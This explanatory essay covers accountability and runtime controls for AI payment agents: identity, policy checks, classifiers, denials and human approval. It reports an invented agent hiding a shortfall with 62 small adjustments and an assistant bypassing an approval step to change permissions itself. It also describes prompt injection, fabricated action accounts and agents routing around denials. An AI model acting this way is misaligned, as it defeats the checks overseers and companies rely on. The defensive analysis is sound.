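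One of Elish's examples is the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off part of the plant's cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but then a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The backup pipes couldn't replace it, because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed this. The automated system had a reading of the cooling water in the steam generator tank, but the operators didn't, so they had to infer the level from another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that too much water was flowing and shut off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

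Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a front-page headline blaming the accident primarily on human error. Elish accepts that the workers' and operators' actions led to the accident and made it worse. But she argues that the focus on them drew attention away from the control room's design and from the managers, who had known about the clogged pipe for weeks and chosen not to shut the reactor down.

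Dana could end up in a similar position. Suppose that, in the invented case, her screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and the words "ready to pay", while the change of bank details appears only in the supplier file. She set the task, so she is an easy person to blame. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), the nearest human operator is often the easiest person to sue, though often not the most culpable. The paper's examples include drivers who agree to take over from a self-driving system immediately when required, but who often have too little time to do it. In an example from *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a medical chatbot recommends drugs that a patient shouldn't take, and the blame goes to the nurse whose job is to catch its mistakes. (Approvers who sign without looking raise a related problem.)

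A better log can make this worse, because delegation puts Dana's name on every payment the agent makes for her. To judge her fairly, the company also needs to know what she could see and what she could change. Elish's argument rests on a few famous accidents and how people described them afterwards. It shows how blame can fall on an operator, but not how often this would happen in a finance department.

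*The Start Button Problem* (2025) assigns more responsibility to operators. It discusses a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that later kills the wrong person. The commander had enough control to be responsible because he chose whether to activate the weapon and could foresee that it might make errors. By the same reasoning, Dana is responsible for whatever ap-agent-07 does after she starts it.

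This is a good answer to anyone who claims that an agent's independence leaves no human responsible. It's less convincing as a way of deciding which human is responsible. Dana pressed the button, but her manager chose the agent, an administrator set its limits, and she might have had no other way to do her job. Someone can also foresee that an agent will sometimes make mistakes without being able to prevent a particular one. The argument therefore seems to apply better to the company, which could have decided not to use the agent.

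### Four hard cases

The four cases that follow are invented.

In the first, a friend of Dana's runs a small repair firm that is already in the supplier file. The friend sends a false invoice for €7,400, and Dana tells ap-agent-07 to pay it. The sum is below the agent's limit, so the payment goes through and leaves this line:

```
10:42:07  user=ap-agent-07  pay EUR 7,400.00  inv 7802
```

If the agent had used Dana's login, the log would have shown the guilty person's name. Because the agent has its own identity, the log shows the program's name instead, so an investigator may start by looking for a software fault. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) warns that blaming a computer can hinder accountability, because people who have found one explanation for an error tend to underestimate the part that humans played.

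Arbel and colleagues expect people who use AI agents to prefer, other things being equal, that the agents' actions are hard to trace back to them. Dana certainly would. The company therefore shouldn't let operators decide whether their names appear in the log. If the payment system records the delegator automatically, the log will show that the agent was acting for Dana, but not that she knew the invoice was false. Her instruction to pay invoice 7802 would look the same if she had believed the invoice was genuine, so the company would need other evidence that she knew, such as her connection to the repair firm.

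In the second case, ap-agent-07 and another payables agent share a key, and one of them sends €9,000 to the wrong account. The company can't tell from the log which agent needs fixing, and cancelling the key stops both. But if the two agents have the same owner, the company can hold her accountable for the payment, whichever agent sent it. Accountability is harder to establish if two departments own the agents, because each can blame the other.

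Arbel and colleagues mention a Brazilian paternity dispute in which a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit it. The court ordered both to pay child support. The invented company could do the same and charge half the loss to each department. That would be unfair to one of them, but it would give both a reason to stop sharing the key. (The departments, unlike the twins, can easily get something of their own.)

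In the third case, the vendor replaces the model behind ap-agent-07 overnight. The agent used to stop whenever a supplier had recently changed its bank details, but now it pays. Its name, key, limits and owner are the same as before, so the log still records the payments under the correct agent, but its months of good behaviour are no longer a good guide to what it will do next.

Philosophers have a similar puzzle about whether the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every plank, one by one. Arbel and colleagues raise the puzzle for AI agents and find no easy rule for how much an agent can change and still be the same agent. The company can decide who should answer without such a rule, as long as it knows who approved the new model. If the vendor switched models without notice, the agent's owner had no chance to test the new one or refuse it, and it would be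 harsh to blame her for that night's payments. A contract that fixes the model version, or requires notice of changes, would give her that chance. It would also help to keep payment limits lower until somebody has tested the new model.

In the fourth case, a reconciliation agent is allowed to post adjustments of up to €100 each, so that bank fees and rounding differences don't delay the monthly accounts. Its operator tells it to clear the open differences by morning. The agent finds that €5,580 is missing and removes the difference with 62 adjustments of €90. The books now balance, and a shortfall that somebody should have investigated no longer appears among the open differences.

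The agent used its own credentials, and every adjustment was within its permissions, but nobody had asked it to hide missing money. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the cryptographic checks on an agent weren't designed to evaluate why it acts. Firms can add rules about behaviour, but an agent can follow every rule and still pursue the wrong objective. The operator's instruction was perhaps careless, but the owner has more to explain. She let an agent whose job was to find differences also write them off, with no limit on the total. Ordinary segregation of duties would have prevented that.

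### Making a legal unit liable

Arbel and colleagues think holding humans liable won't be enough in cases like the fourth. People use agents to avoid making every decision themselves, and they can't monitor each step without losing much of that benefit. So the law would also need a way to influence the agents directly, which is difficult when nobody can say where one agent ends and another begins.

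They distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals so that a penalty reaches the unit that misbehaved. They illustrate the difficulty with an invented story set in 2030, in which a user lets an AI agent improve his home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents have been shut down, nobody claims the copy that approved the connection, and it isn't clear how many agents were involved.

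Under their proposal, nobody would have to count them. It would create a new kind of legal entity, the algorithmic corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AI systems run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. At the start, an AI manager would receive a cryptographic key with full powers, and it could issue narrower tokens to other AI systems. One copy might be allowed to view network settings, and another to spend up to $100. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys needed to check its signatures.

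Any action that carried a valid A-corp credential would legally be the A-corp's action. The A-corp couldn't escape liability by arguing that one of its sub-agents had exceeded its instructions, because the law wouldn't recognise the sub-agent as a separate actor. A bank would check the credential and its limits without having to decide whether it was dealing with the same agent as yesterday.

The registry would provide thin identity, while thick identity is supposed to emerge from incentives. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve their goals, and an A-corp that caused harm would lose some of both. Its AI manager would therefore have a reason to share the powerful keys only with systems with the same goals. Managers that chose badly would waste their A-corps' resources, and those A-corps would eventually fail. Arbel and colleagues expect the surviving A-corps to behave like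 coherent agents.

The proposal handles some of the invented cases well. Two agents that shared an A-corp's key would count as one for legal purposes. Replacing a model overnight wouldn't change who was liable. The A-corp would also be liable for any harm from the reconciliation agent's 62 adjustments, whatever the agent had been trying to do. But in the false invoice case, the registry would identify the A-corp's owners, not Dana. Finding her would still require the company to record who had given the agent its task.

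The most serious objection for accountability is that an A-corp could protect the people behind it. Arbel and colleagues would generally limit the owners' liability to what they have invested, as with an ordinary corporation. Suppose the invented company put its payment agent into an A-corp with assets of €20,000, and the agent sent €48,200 of a customer's money to a fraudster. The customer would know which unit was liable, but even if the A-corp gave up all its assets, they would still be €28,200 short. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* objects to treating agents as deciders at all, arguing that rules which do so let accountability shift to a subject that doesn't exist.

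Arbel and colleagues have a partial reply. They want courts to be aggressive in making A-corp owners pay personally when an A-corp has too little capital or is a cover for fraud, as courts can already do with other corporations. They would give no protection to owners who directly ordered the wrongdoing, and would accept more liability for owners if experience showed a need for it. But a customer would have to go to court to benefit from most of this. Requiring minimum capital or insurance would be more dependable, at least for A-corps that handle other people's money.

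They also haven't shown that the incentives would work. They point to current agents' ability to adapt to costs and constraints, and have built an online simulation in which language models respond to legal penalties. This is some evidence that models can take penalties into account, but it falls far short of showing that collections of AI systems would organise themselves into stable units. In the meantime, the victims of badly run A-corps would bear losses.

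A company that runs its own agents is already a legal entity that can own property and be sued, so it would gain little from an A-corp. An A-corp would be more useful when agents from several firms work together and an outsider can't tell which firm to approach.

### Identity is not authority

Even a perfect identity system can establish only that ap-agent-07 made a request. It can't establish that the agent had authority, meaning that someone entitled to give permission did so for this action and this purpose. Similarly, an employee's passport proves who she is, but not that her employer sent her to sign a contract.

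Technical permission isn't quite the same as authority either. The invented reconciliation agent had permission to post all 62 of its adjustments, but that permission was meant for bank fees and rounding differences. In a related problem, an attacker tricks a program into misusing its own legitimate access. Security specialists call such a program a "confused deputy", and prompt injection can turn a payment agent into one.

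Common tools don't yet record enough to deal with this. Otsuka and colleagues point out that when an agent uses a tool through the Model Context Protocol, the request has no verifiable link to the user's consent, the check that allowed it or the chain of people and agents behind it. The evidence may also be spread across the logs of several tools. A company that wants to establish authority afterwards has to connect these pieces when the agent makes the request. For the invented €48,200 invoice, the record might look like this:

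```
time          10:42:07
agent         ap-agent-07, instructions v12, model version 3.1
acting for    dana
instruction   "Pay invoice 7731"
authority     known suppliers, up to EUR 10,000 per invoice
              and EUR 50,000 per day
purpose       settle genuine supplier invoices
granted by    head of accounts payable, in force on this date
request       EUR 48,200.00, inv 7731, account changed 2 days ago
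result        refused: above invoice limit
```

The "granted by" entry matters because only someone who has authority can grant it. If the head of accounts payable could approve only €5,000 herself, she shouldn't have been able to give the agent €10,000. The company also has to keep the limits as they stood at the time, since somebody may change them before the investigation starts. A reviewer can compare the payment with the stated purpose, although deciding whether they match may take human judgement. The line about the changed account is there partly for Dana's sake. If her screen didn't show the change, the company should record that too.

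This record would resolve the objection for the invented payment. Dana asked for the payment and ap-agent-07 submitted it, but neither the agent's own limits nor Dana's instruction authorized a payment of €48,200.

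## What happens when an agent's action is denied

In the invented case, the payment system refused ap-agent-07's request to pay €48,200. The refusal could mean that nobody may make this payment, that someone more senior may make it, or only that a fact is missing. The agent and the staff need to respond differently to each of these, so the system has to show them which one applies.

### Four outcomes

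A policy check is the test, run outside the agent, that decides whether a requested action may go ahead. For payments it needs four possible outcomes:

- Allow: the system carries out the action as submitted.
- Hold for more information: the system neither pays nor refuses until somebody supplies a particular fact, such as confirmation of an account number.
- Denial with escalation: the system refuses the action as submitted and puts it to an approver, a human with authority to approve, change or reject it.
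- Final denial: the system refuses, and no approver in the workflow can lift the refusal.

A hold differs from an escalation because a junior clerk can end it by finding the missing information, for example by phoning the supplier. A denial has to be escalated because the clerk doesn't have the authority to lift it, however much she finds out.

Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has a similar scheme for software work. In its auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The configuration guide from Anthropic describes hard denials, which nothing the user says can lift, and soft denials, which the user can lift by asking for the exact action. A vague request isn't enough. Asking the agent to clean up a project, for example, doesn't authorize it to overwrite the project's shared history. (By that standard, "clear the backlog before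 lunch" wouldn't authorize any particular payment either.)

In Claude Code, the person who set the task can lift a soft denial. This part of the scheme doesn't suit payments. In the invented company, Dana set the task, so maker-checker bars her from lifting the denial.

A final denial applies only within the workflow. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a user who wants a hard-denied action can leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Finance staff can also bypass a denial, for example by entering a payment by hand on the bank's website, so these workarounds need their own maker-checker step.

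### Sorting payments

The invented company could sort its agent's requests by amount, whether it could get the money back, how new the payee is, and how much the agent has already paid out. The table does this for some invented requests, using the agent's limits of €10,000 per invoice and €50,000 a day.

| Invented request | Deciding fact | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| €640 to a supplier whose account hasn't changed in years | Small sum, known payee | Allow |
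| €30,000 between two of the company's own accounts | The company can send it back | Allow, under a separate limit for internal transfers |
| €8,200 to a supplier that changed banks two days ago | The name is old but the account is new | Hold until somebody confirms the account |
| €14,000 to a known supplier and account | Above the limit for one invoice | Denial, escalated to Omar |
| €6,000 to a known supplier, after €47,000 of payments that day | The day's total would reach €53,000 | Denial, escalated to Omar |
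| €3,100 for an invoice that the company has already paid in full | Nobody should pay it twice | Final denial |
| A change to the agent's own limits | The agent would be setting its own authority | Final denial |

If the company sorted requests by amount alone, the €30,000 transfer would look riskiest, and the €8,200 payment would go straight through.

Whether the company can undo a payment also depends on timing. If it releases payments each morning, staff can cancel anything the agent enters in the afternoon until the next morning's release. The company can therefore let the agent prepare larger payments than the agent is allowed to release.

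Final denials should be rare, because staff will work outside the system if it blocks legitimate work. Even the rule against paying an invoice twice can block a legitimate payment, for example when somebody has marked the invoice as paid by mistake. The remedy is to correct the record and submit a new request, which is safer than giving Omar the power to pay an invoice twice.

### Two rules for one payment

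Suppose the invented company tests each request against the rules below, and ap-agent-07 has made no other payments that day. The €48,200 invoice gives these results:

```
1  Invoice missing, already paid, or payee blocked?      no
2  Bank details changed in last 30 days, unconfirmed?    yes   hold
3  Invoice above EUR 10,000?                             yes   deny, escalate to treasury
4  Day's total above EUR 50,000?                         no
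5  None of the above?                                    no    (would allow)
```

Rules 2 and 3 both apply, and each needs its own response. Omar can approve a payment above the agent's limit, but his approval doesn't show that the account is genuine. A phone call to the supplier's old number can establish whether it is.

When an action matches two rules, a system that stops at the first match can leave the second out of its request for approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode follows a fixed order, and the first matching step decides. If the invented company did the same and put the amount rule first, Omar might receive a request about a large invoice from an old supplier, with no mention of the new account. If his approval then released the payment without another check, the money could go to a fraudster.

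Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a policy check that combines all the rules. Their program intercepts each action an agent attempts and tests it against rules written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It allows the action only if all of these are true:

```
at least one permission covers the action
AND the action meets every requirement
AND no prohibition applies
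AND the program can evaluate the rules without an error
```

Meeting one requirement can't make up for missing another. The last condition deals with missing data. For example, a program might pay a supplier unless the bank details have changed recently. If the supplier file doesn't return the date of the last change, a carelessly written program would treat the missing date as no recent change and pay, while LeanGuard would refuse the payment.

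For the invented payment, it makes sense to phone the supplier before asking Omar. If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, somebody corrects the file and Omar doesn't need to consider the request. If the supplier confirms the account, Omar only has to decide whether to approve the amount. The system should run every rule again before it pays, because other payments may have used up the day's allowance in the meantime.

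The agent shouldn't be able to end the hold itself. It might find an email confirming the new account, but a fraudster could have faked that email too. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, includes cases in which an agent's sources contradict each other. The agent should report the disagreement, and it fails if it silently picks one source. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that helps with a decision from information that grants permission. An email can show which account somebody wants the agent to use, but it can't authorize the payment. LeanGuard enforces this distinction by never accepting as evidence the text that an agent's tools return. An agent can't pass the check by reporting that the customer has already agreed.

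### Why the check has to be outside the agent

Limits that exist only in an agent's instructions are weak. Anthropic explains that in Claude Code, instructions affect what the model tries to do, but the software around the model determines what it is allowed to do. An agent that misunderstands its instructions, or follows ones a fraudster has planted, will also misapply any check it runs on itself.

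Sankar and colleagues measured how well an outside check prevents agents from taking forbidden actions. Five fairly small language models acted as customer-service agents for a shop, an airline and a phone company, serving simulated customers. The agents were given each company's written policy. They carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, without the check and none with it. We can infer little about payments or larger models from the 2% rate of conversations with a violation, but the study shows that agents can break written rules they have been given.

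The guarantee holds only if every action with consequences passes through the check and the data the check uses is right. If ap-agent-07 could also pay through the bank's website, the payment system's rules wouldn't apply to those payments. If the supplier file records the new account as confirmed when nobody confirmed it, rule 2 will let the payment through.

### Fixed rules and classifiers

The rules above are fixed. They compare facts such as amounts, dates and names on a list. A fixed rule gives the same result every time, and an auditor can look up the reason. It will catch every invoice above €10,000 if the system has the right amount. It misses whatever its writers didn't think of, such as the invented reconciliation agent's 62 adjustments, each of which was within the rules.

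Writing the rules also takes work. Sankar and colleagues needed 45 rules to cover 43 tools. An AI model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The team proved mathematically that its program applies the rules correctly, but the proof doesn't show whether the rules themselves are right.

Strict rules can also block a lot of legitimate work. In a second test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read certain records but not change anything. Attacks that put malicious instructions directly to the agent succeeded 5.9% of the time, down from 57.9%. But the agents completed only 12.5% of legitimate tasks, down from 53.1%, mostly because many of those tasks required a change, as a payment would.

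The alternative is a classifier, an AI model that labels actions as acceptable or unacceptable. It can assess things that are hard to write as rules, such as whether an action fits what the user asked for. It might have flagged the 62 identical write-offs as an unusual way to balance the books. But it makes mistakes that are hard to predict, and each review adds some delay and computation.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage classifier that decides whether to block an agent's actions. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and blocks when in doubt, which stops 8.5% of ordinary actions. The second stage reasons at more length about the blocked actions and clears most of them. In Anthropic's March 2026 figures, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and missed 17% of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which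 the agent went beyond what the user wanted while trying to help.

The second sample is small, with only 52 actions. Seventeen percent of that is about nine actions, and the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that went unnoticed.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent. In the invented case, a classifier might make the same mistake by taking Dana's instruction to pay invoice 7731 as consent to use the new account, which she may not have known about.

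The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. This keeps out the agent's arguments and most planted instructions, but it also means the classifier can't determine where the agent got a particular detail. This is a serious gap for payments, where it matters whether an account number came from a verified record or from yesterday's email. Claude Code now lets firms attach notes to a tool's results for the classifier to read, so a company could include the date the account number was last changed, though a fixed rule would use that date more reliably.

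In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous software tasks. Auto mode let through 81% of all unsafe actions and 70.3% of those its classifier reviewed. They warn that these figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed the tasks to test the limits of what the user had authorized. A finance department should still take the result seriously, because fraudsters design requests to look authorized.

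Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In August 2026 it reported that the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks from Apollo Research, an outside safety company, had fallen from 12% to 7%. It also reported that the classifier caught dangerous commands more often than 1,053 paid human testers did. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

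For payments, it seems best to use both methods but allow the classifier only to add restrictions. Claude Code already supports part of this, because firms can set fixed denials that apply before the classifier checks an action and that nothing later can override. In the invented company, the classifier could turn an allowed payment into a hold but couldn't lift a denial. If the 0.4% error rate carried over to payments, which nobody has shown, this would cause about four unnecessary holds per thousand payments.

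### What to tell the agent

An agent that learns only that an action failed may try it again. Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals with refusals that stated the broken rule and gave a hint, such as a reminder to ask the customer for confirmation. With bare refusals, agents made 983 blocked attempts at 620 different actions, or about 1.6 attempts per action. With explanations, they made 719 blocked attempts at 526 actions, or about 1.4 per action. Agents later completed 34 of the denied actions properly after bare refusals (5.5%) and 48 after explanations (9.1%). Overall task success was two percentage points higher with explanations, but that could be due to chance.

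Explanations help somewhat, although more than 90% of the denied actions still didn't go ahead. In many cases that was the right result. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) points out that an agent can't fix a permission denial and should stop trying and tell the user. The most useful thing to tell the agent is therefore whether the problem is one it can fix, such as a date in the wrong format, or one it can't, such as a lack of authority.

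Giving an agent a detailed reason for a denial is risky because the agent may use it to reshape the request until it passes. Sankar and colleagues built a tool that deliberately does something similar, searching for a close variant of the denied action that the rules would allow. In one of their examples, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget, and the tool cuts a request for 70 units to 40. The tool accepts only changes that preserve the user's intent, so it reduces the amount only when the task allows a smaller one.

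An over-limit invoice shows why that condition is necessary, because the closest request that would pass is the first part of a split payment. Keeping the limit secret wouldn't help much, since everyone in the department knows it and somebody has probably put it in the agent's instructions. It's better to design the limit so that splitting a payment doesn't get around it.

Some reasons should still stay hidden. If the system explained exactly which pattern had triggered a fraud check, a fraudster who could influence or read the agent's messages would learn what to avoid. In most sessions, Claude Code tells the agent only the name of the rule it broke, such as "Data Exfiltration". For the invented payment, the message to the agent could be:

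```
request    pay EUR 48,200.00, inv 7731
status     not paid
reason     above your authority; bank details not yet confirmed
next       staff will confirm the details, then treasury will decide
locked     all payments against inv 7731 until then
continue   other invoices
```

The payment system has to enforce the lock itself, since an agent might ignore the message. Dana should get the message too, because she may have information about the supplier that the agent doesn't.

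### Limits that add up

Adding up the payments for each invoice would stop ap-agent-07 from paying the invented €48,200 in five parts of €9,640. The second part would bring the total to €19,280, so the system would refuse it.

But by then the agent would already have sent €9,640 to an account that nobody had confirmed. The system should therefore compare the full value of the invoice with the limit before it allows any payment towards it. The two limits then become:

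```
larger of (invoice value, paid + pending + requested)   <=  EUR 10,000
paid today + pending today + requested                  <=  EUR 50,000
```

In the first line, "paid" and "pending" refer to payments towards the same invoice. The invented invoice is worth €48,200, so a request for even one euro of it would fail.

Pending payments have to count because an agent can send requests much faster than a bank completes them. If ap-agent-07 requested payment of ten different €9,000 invoices within a second, and the system counted only completed payments, each request would seem to be the first of the day. All ten could pass, for a total of €90,000. LeanGuard avoids this by recording an allowed action before it runs, so the next decision takes it into account. If the outcome is unknown, perhaps because the connection failed, the amount stays reserved and the system doesn't automatically retry.

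Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a session's history and budget to reject forbidden combinations of actions. Its guarantee depends on the system making one decision at a time. A payment system needs to do the same, so it should check the total and reserve the money in a single step.

Totals for each invoice don't stop a fraudster who sends five invoices for €9,640 each, so the company also needs totals for each supplier and each receiving account. These should include payments by staff and other agents. A €50,000 daily limit that resets at midnight allows up to €100,000 in the minutes around midnight, so a rolling 24-hour total is safer.

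Each extra limit on total payments will also stop some legitimate ones. A supplier might ask for a 30% deposit, or send a dozen small invoices at the end of the month. Treasury could approve such arrangements in advance, with a fixed total and account, but the agent shouldn't be able to create these approvals.

### When denials repeat

Agents vary in how they respond to a refusal. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 programming agents on software tasks under increasingly strict security restrictions. The agents didn't know about the restrictions until something failed. Some then tried again, some looked for another route, and some gave up. On the 82 tasks still known to be solvable under the strictest restrictions, success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that ended early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Most of the extra failures came from agents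 that ran out of time or produced a wrong solution.

Looking for another route was often reasonable in those tasks, because the agents were supposed to solve the problem by any means the restrictions allowed. But when a company denies a payment, it may want to prevent the agent from making that payment another way.

In other experiments, agents did stop. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying access, although the login worked. Claude Code agents stopped at the notice even when their instructions claimed that the owner had authorized the check. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) studied a search tool that refused, with an explanation, when its documents didn't contain the answer. With these refusals, three models declined to answer 83.7% of such questions, up from 24.4% without them. Two other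 models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, declined only 3.2%, up from 1.4%. This range suggests that a company should retest how its agent handles refusals whenever the vendor changes the model, although a failed search is different from a permission denial.

When Claude Code's auto mode denies an action, it returns the denial to the agent as the action's result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. The agent then keeps working, so one mistaken denial doesn't end a long task. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code escalates to the human.

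When no human was available, the March version ended the run. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action still doesn't go ahead, but the agent continues working. Neither is ideal for overnight payments. Ending the run could leave hundreds of ordinary invoices unpaid, while continuing would let an agent that may be following a fraudster's instructions keep making payments below its limit. The invented company could instead suspend the agent's power to pay after repeated denials but let it keep preparing payments for staff to review in the morning.

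The thresholds for escalating denials to a human would need changing too. A programming agent may attempt hundreds of actions in a session, and its user can reverse many of them, so it makes sense to let the agent try something else before escalating. A payment above the agent's authority should go to an approver after the first denial, because the agent can do nothing useful about it. Counting denials would still help the company find an agent that keeps requesting things it shouldn't. The company should keep each agent's count across sessions so that restarting the agent doesn't reset it.

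## How a denied action reaches a human approver

In the invented case, the payment system has refused to pay €48,200, and the request now has to reach Omar. Emailing him would be easy. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, published *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) with financial and technology firms in July 2026. The paper describes escalation today as "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag". Boksic (2026) quotes this description in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, a commentary on a software vendor's blog, and reports that the paper criticises such messages for having no deadline and leaving no audit record.

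An email also leaves it unclear what Omar agreed to. If he replies "ok" and the agent then submits the payment with a different account number, nothing in his reply shows the change.

A safer escalation takes eight steps, each of which prevents a particular failure. For the invented payment they are:

| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| Freeze the request | The agent changes the account while Omar is deciding |
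| Choose the approver | Dana approves a payment that she asked for herself |
| Assemble the evidence | Omar sees only the agent's version of events |
| Authenticate the approver | The agent clicks "approve" in Omar's browser |
| Record the decision | Nobody can show later what Omar saw and agreed to |
| Recheck the facts | The money goes out although a colleague has since paid the invoice |
| Execute once | A lost reply from the bank leads to a second payment |
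| Close the record | The books show "approved" for a payment that never arrived |

An agent that can bypass these steps may do so without any bad intent. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for businesses, describes a test of an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was out and the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, without being told to, the assistant skipped the request and tried to change the permission directly. Vuppala's solution gives the agent a connection that can only check access. A separate service holds the credential that can change access, and acts only on a recorded approval. Likewise, ap-agent-07 should hold no credential that the bank would accept for payments above its limit.

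### Freezing the request

To freeze a request, the payment system stores its own copy, which nobody can edit. If Dana notices a mistake, she withdraws the request and the agent submits a new one, which goes through the policy check from the beginning. The system should also save copies of the invoice and other documents. Otherwise someone could replace a file after Omar has read it.

The system also has to reserve spending capacity, as it does for other pending payments. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, describe a protocol from the identity company ChainIT that reserves capacity before anyone asks for approval. In the invented company, counting the €48,200 against ap-agent-07's daily limit would leave the agent only €1,800 for other invoices until Omar answered. It makes more sense to count it against Omar's limit, because the payment would rely on his authority.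 Blackburn and colleagues also treat a human approval as separate authority for one transaction. The agent's standing limits stay the same, so the next invoice for €48,200 would need its own approval.

### Who may approve

The maker-checker rule excludes Dana as an approver because Dana set the task. Omar needs authority over this amount. Blackburn and colleagues require an approver to have independent authority for the transaction and point out that approval "cannot cure a lack of authority". If Omar's approval limit were only €40,000, the system shouldn't offer him the request.

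Independent authority doesn't guarantee an independent person, however. In one of the paper's examples, a finance director called Jane delegates small payments to a procurement agent. When the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, Jane and one other authorised person have to approve it. Jane has enough authority, but she also set the agent up, so only her colleague comes to the request with no stake in it. A firm therefore needs rules about who the approver is as well as what they may approve. For the invented payment, the approver must be someone who:

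```
has authority today for at least EUR 48,200
did not set the agent's task or edit the request
did not change the supplier's bank details
controls no other login or agent that did any of these
```

The third rule exists because whoever changed the bank details may be dishonest or may have believed a fraudster's email. The agent's owner, the head of accounts payable, would meet all four rules if her limit were high enough. She is still a second-best choice because she is accountable for how well the agent works and may be reluctant to delay its payments.

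The payment system should choose the approver from a list that the agent can't edit. An agent that picked its own approvers could end up sending every request to whoever approves fastest, because that gets invoices paid. If a manager rejects a request, the reason should appear on any later request for the same invoice, so that nobody can take it to another manager who doesn't know about the rejection.

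Using an agent also removes a human check. A clerk used to compare the invoice with the order before a colleague checked the payment. Now Dana may type only "Pay invoice 7731", so Omar is the first person to look at the details. A company that relied on two people to examine large payments should require two human approvers above some amount. In the protocol Blackburn and colleagues describe, both approvers must approve the same individual transaction. One click on a batch of forty payments counts only if it is tied to each payment separately.

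### Whether a second agent can be the checker

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, calls human oversight a pragmatic control in high-stakes settings but notes that it raises costs and slows responses. A second AI agent could check a request in seconds, and fatigue would not make it read a long contract less carefully.

But a second check adds little if it fails on the same payments as the first. Suppose the paying agent and the checking agent each miss 10% of fraudulent requests. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1% of fraudulent requests would get past both. If the checking agent missed 70% of those the paying agent missed, 7% of all fraudulent requests would get past both.

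Two agents built on one model may well make related mistakes, since whatever makes a forged letter convincing to one is likely to work on the other. The IMF lists correlated agent behaviour among the risks in a note on AI agents in payments. Using models from different vendors probably helps, but less so if both agents read the same planted email. The checker should look up the supplier's record itself instead of relying on the file that the first agent prepared. A company can measure the overlap by giving both agents the same set of known bad requests and counting how many both of them miss. (People share mistakes too, as the three employees who handled Citibank's Revlon payment did.)

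Even an excellent checking agent would have no authority of its own. Blackburn and colleagues call an agent "a subject of authority, not a source of it". A company could write a rule that lets a checking agent approve payments up to €50,000, but this would in effect raise the amount software can pay with no human involved. The company should make that decision openly, rather than by relabelling an agent as an approver.

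A checking agent, like a classifier in the policy check, is more useful if it can only add restrictions. It could reject a request, ask for a missing document or add a warning for Omar.

### What the request has to show

Omar needs enough information to disagree with the agent. For the invented payment, and assuming that the supplier has confirmed the change of bank, his screen might show:

```
REQUEST R-318                              answer by 16:00 today

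Pay            (the supplier), EUR 48,200.00, inv 7731
Requested by   ap-agent-07, acting for dana
Rules          invoice above agent's EUR 10,000 limit
               bank details changed 2 days ago

FROM COMPANY RECORDS
Old account    ends 2201, 31 payments since 2021
New account    ends 7745, no payments yet
Changed by     supplier records clerk, after an email
Order          EUR 48,200.00, delivery complete
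Phone check    supplier read out the new account at 11:25

FROM THE AGENT, NOT VERIFIED
"Supplier has moved banks. Please approve today."

IF YOU REFUSE  nothing is paid; invoice is due in 6 days,
               then interest of about EUR 11 a day
DOCUMENTS      invoice, order, delivery record, change email
```

Except for the agent's statement, the payment system should fill in everything from sources the agent can't write to. The document links should open the system's saved copies, not files the agent supplies.

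SAFR puts the evidence into a "governance envelope". Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents*, a law firm's summary, describes this as a single structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what supports the decision. This record is a big improvement on an email, but the agent may have written much of it. According to Boksic, the SAFR paper warns that a sophisticated prompt injection could produce a false but consistent account of the agent's steps. In the invented case, the agent might report that it had checked the new account against the contract when it had never opened the contract. Boksic recommends comparing the agent's account with a separate record of the requests it sent to other systems, which is sound advice even though his company sells such records.

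The telephone call provides evidence from outside the company's systems. Someone other than Dana or the clerk who changed the file should call a number that was on file before the bank details changed. A fraudster who had changed both the phone number and the bank details would answer a call to the latest number. The caller should also ask the supplier to read out the new account number, because a busy person could too easily say yes to "Have you moved to the account ending 7745?"

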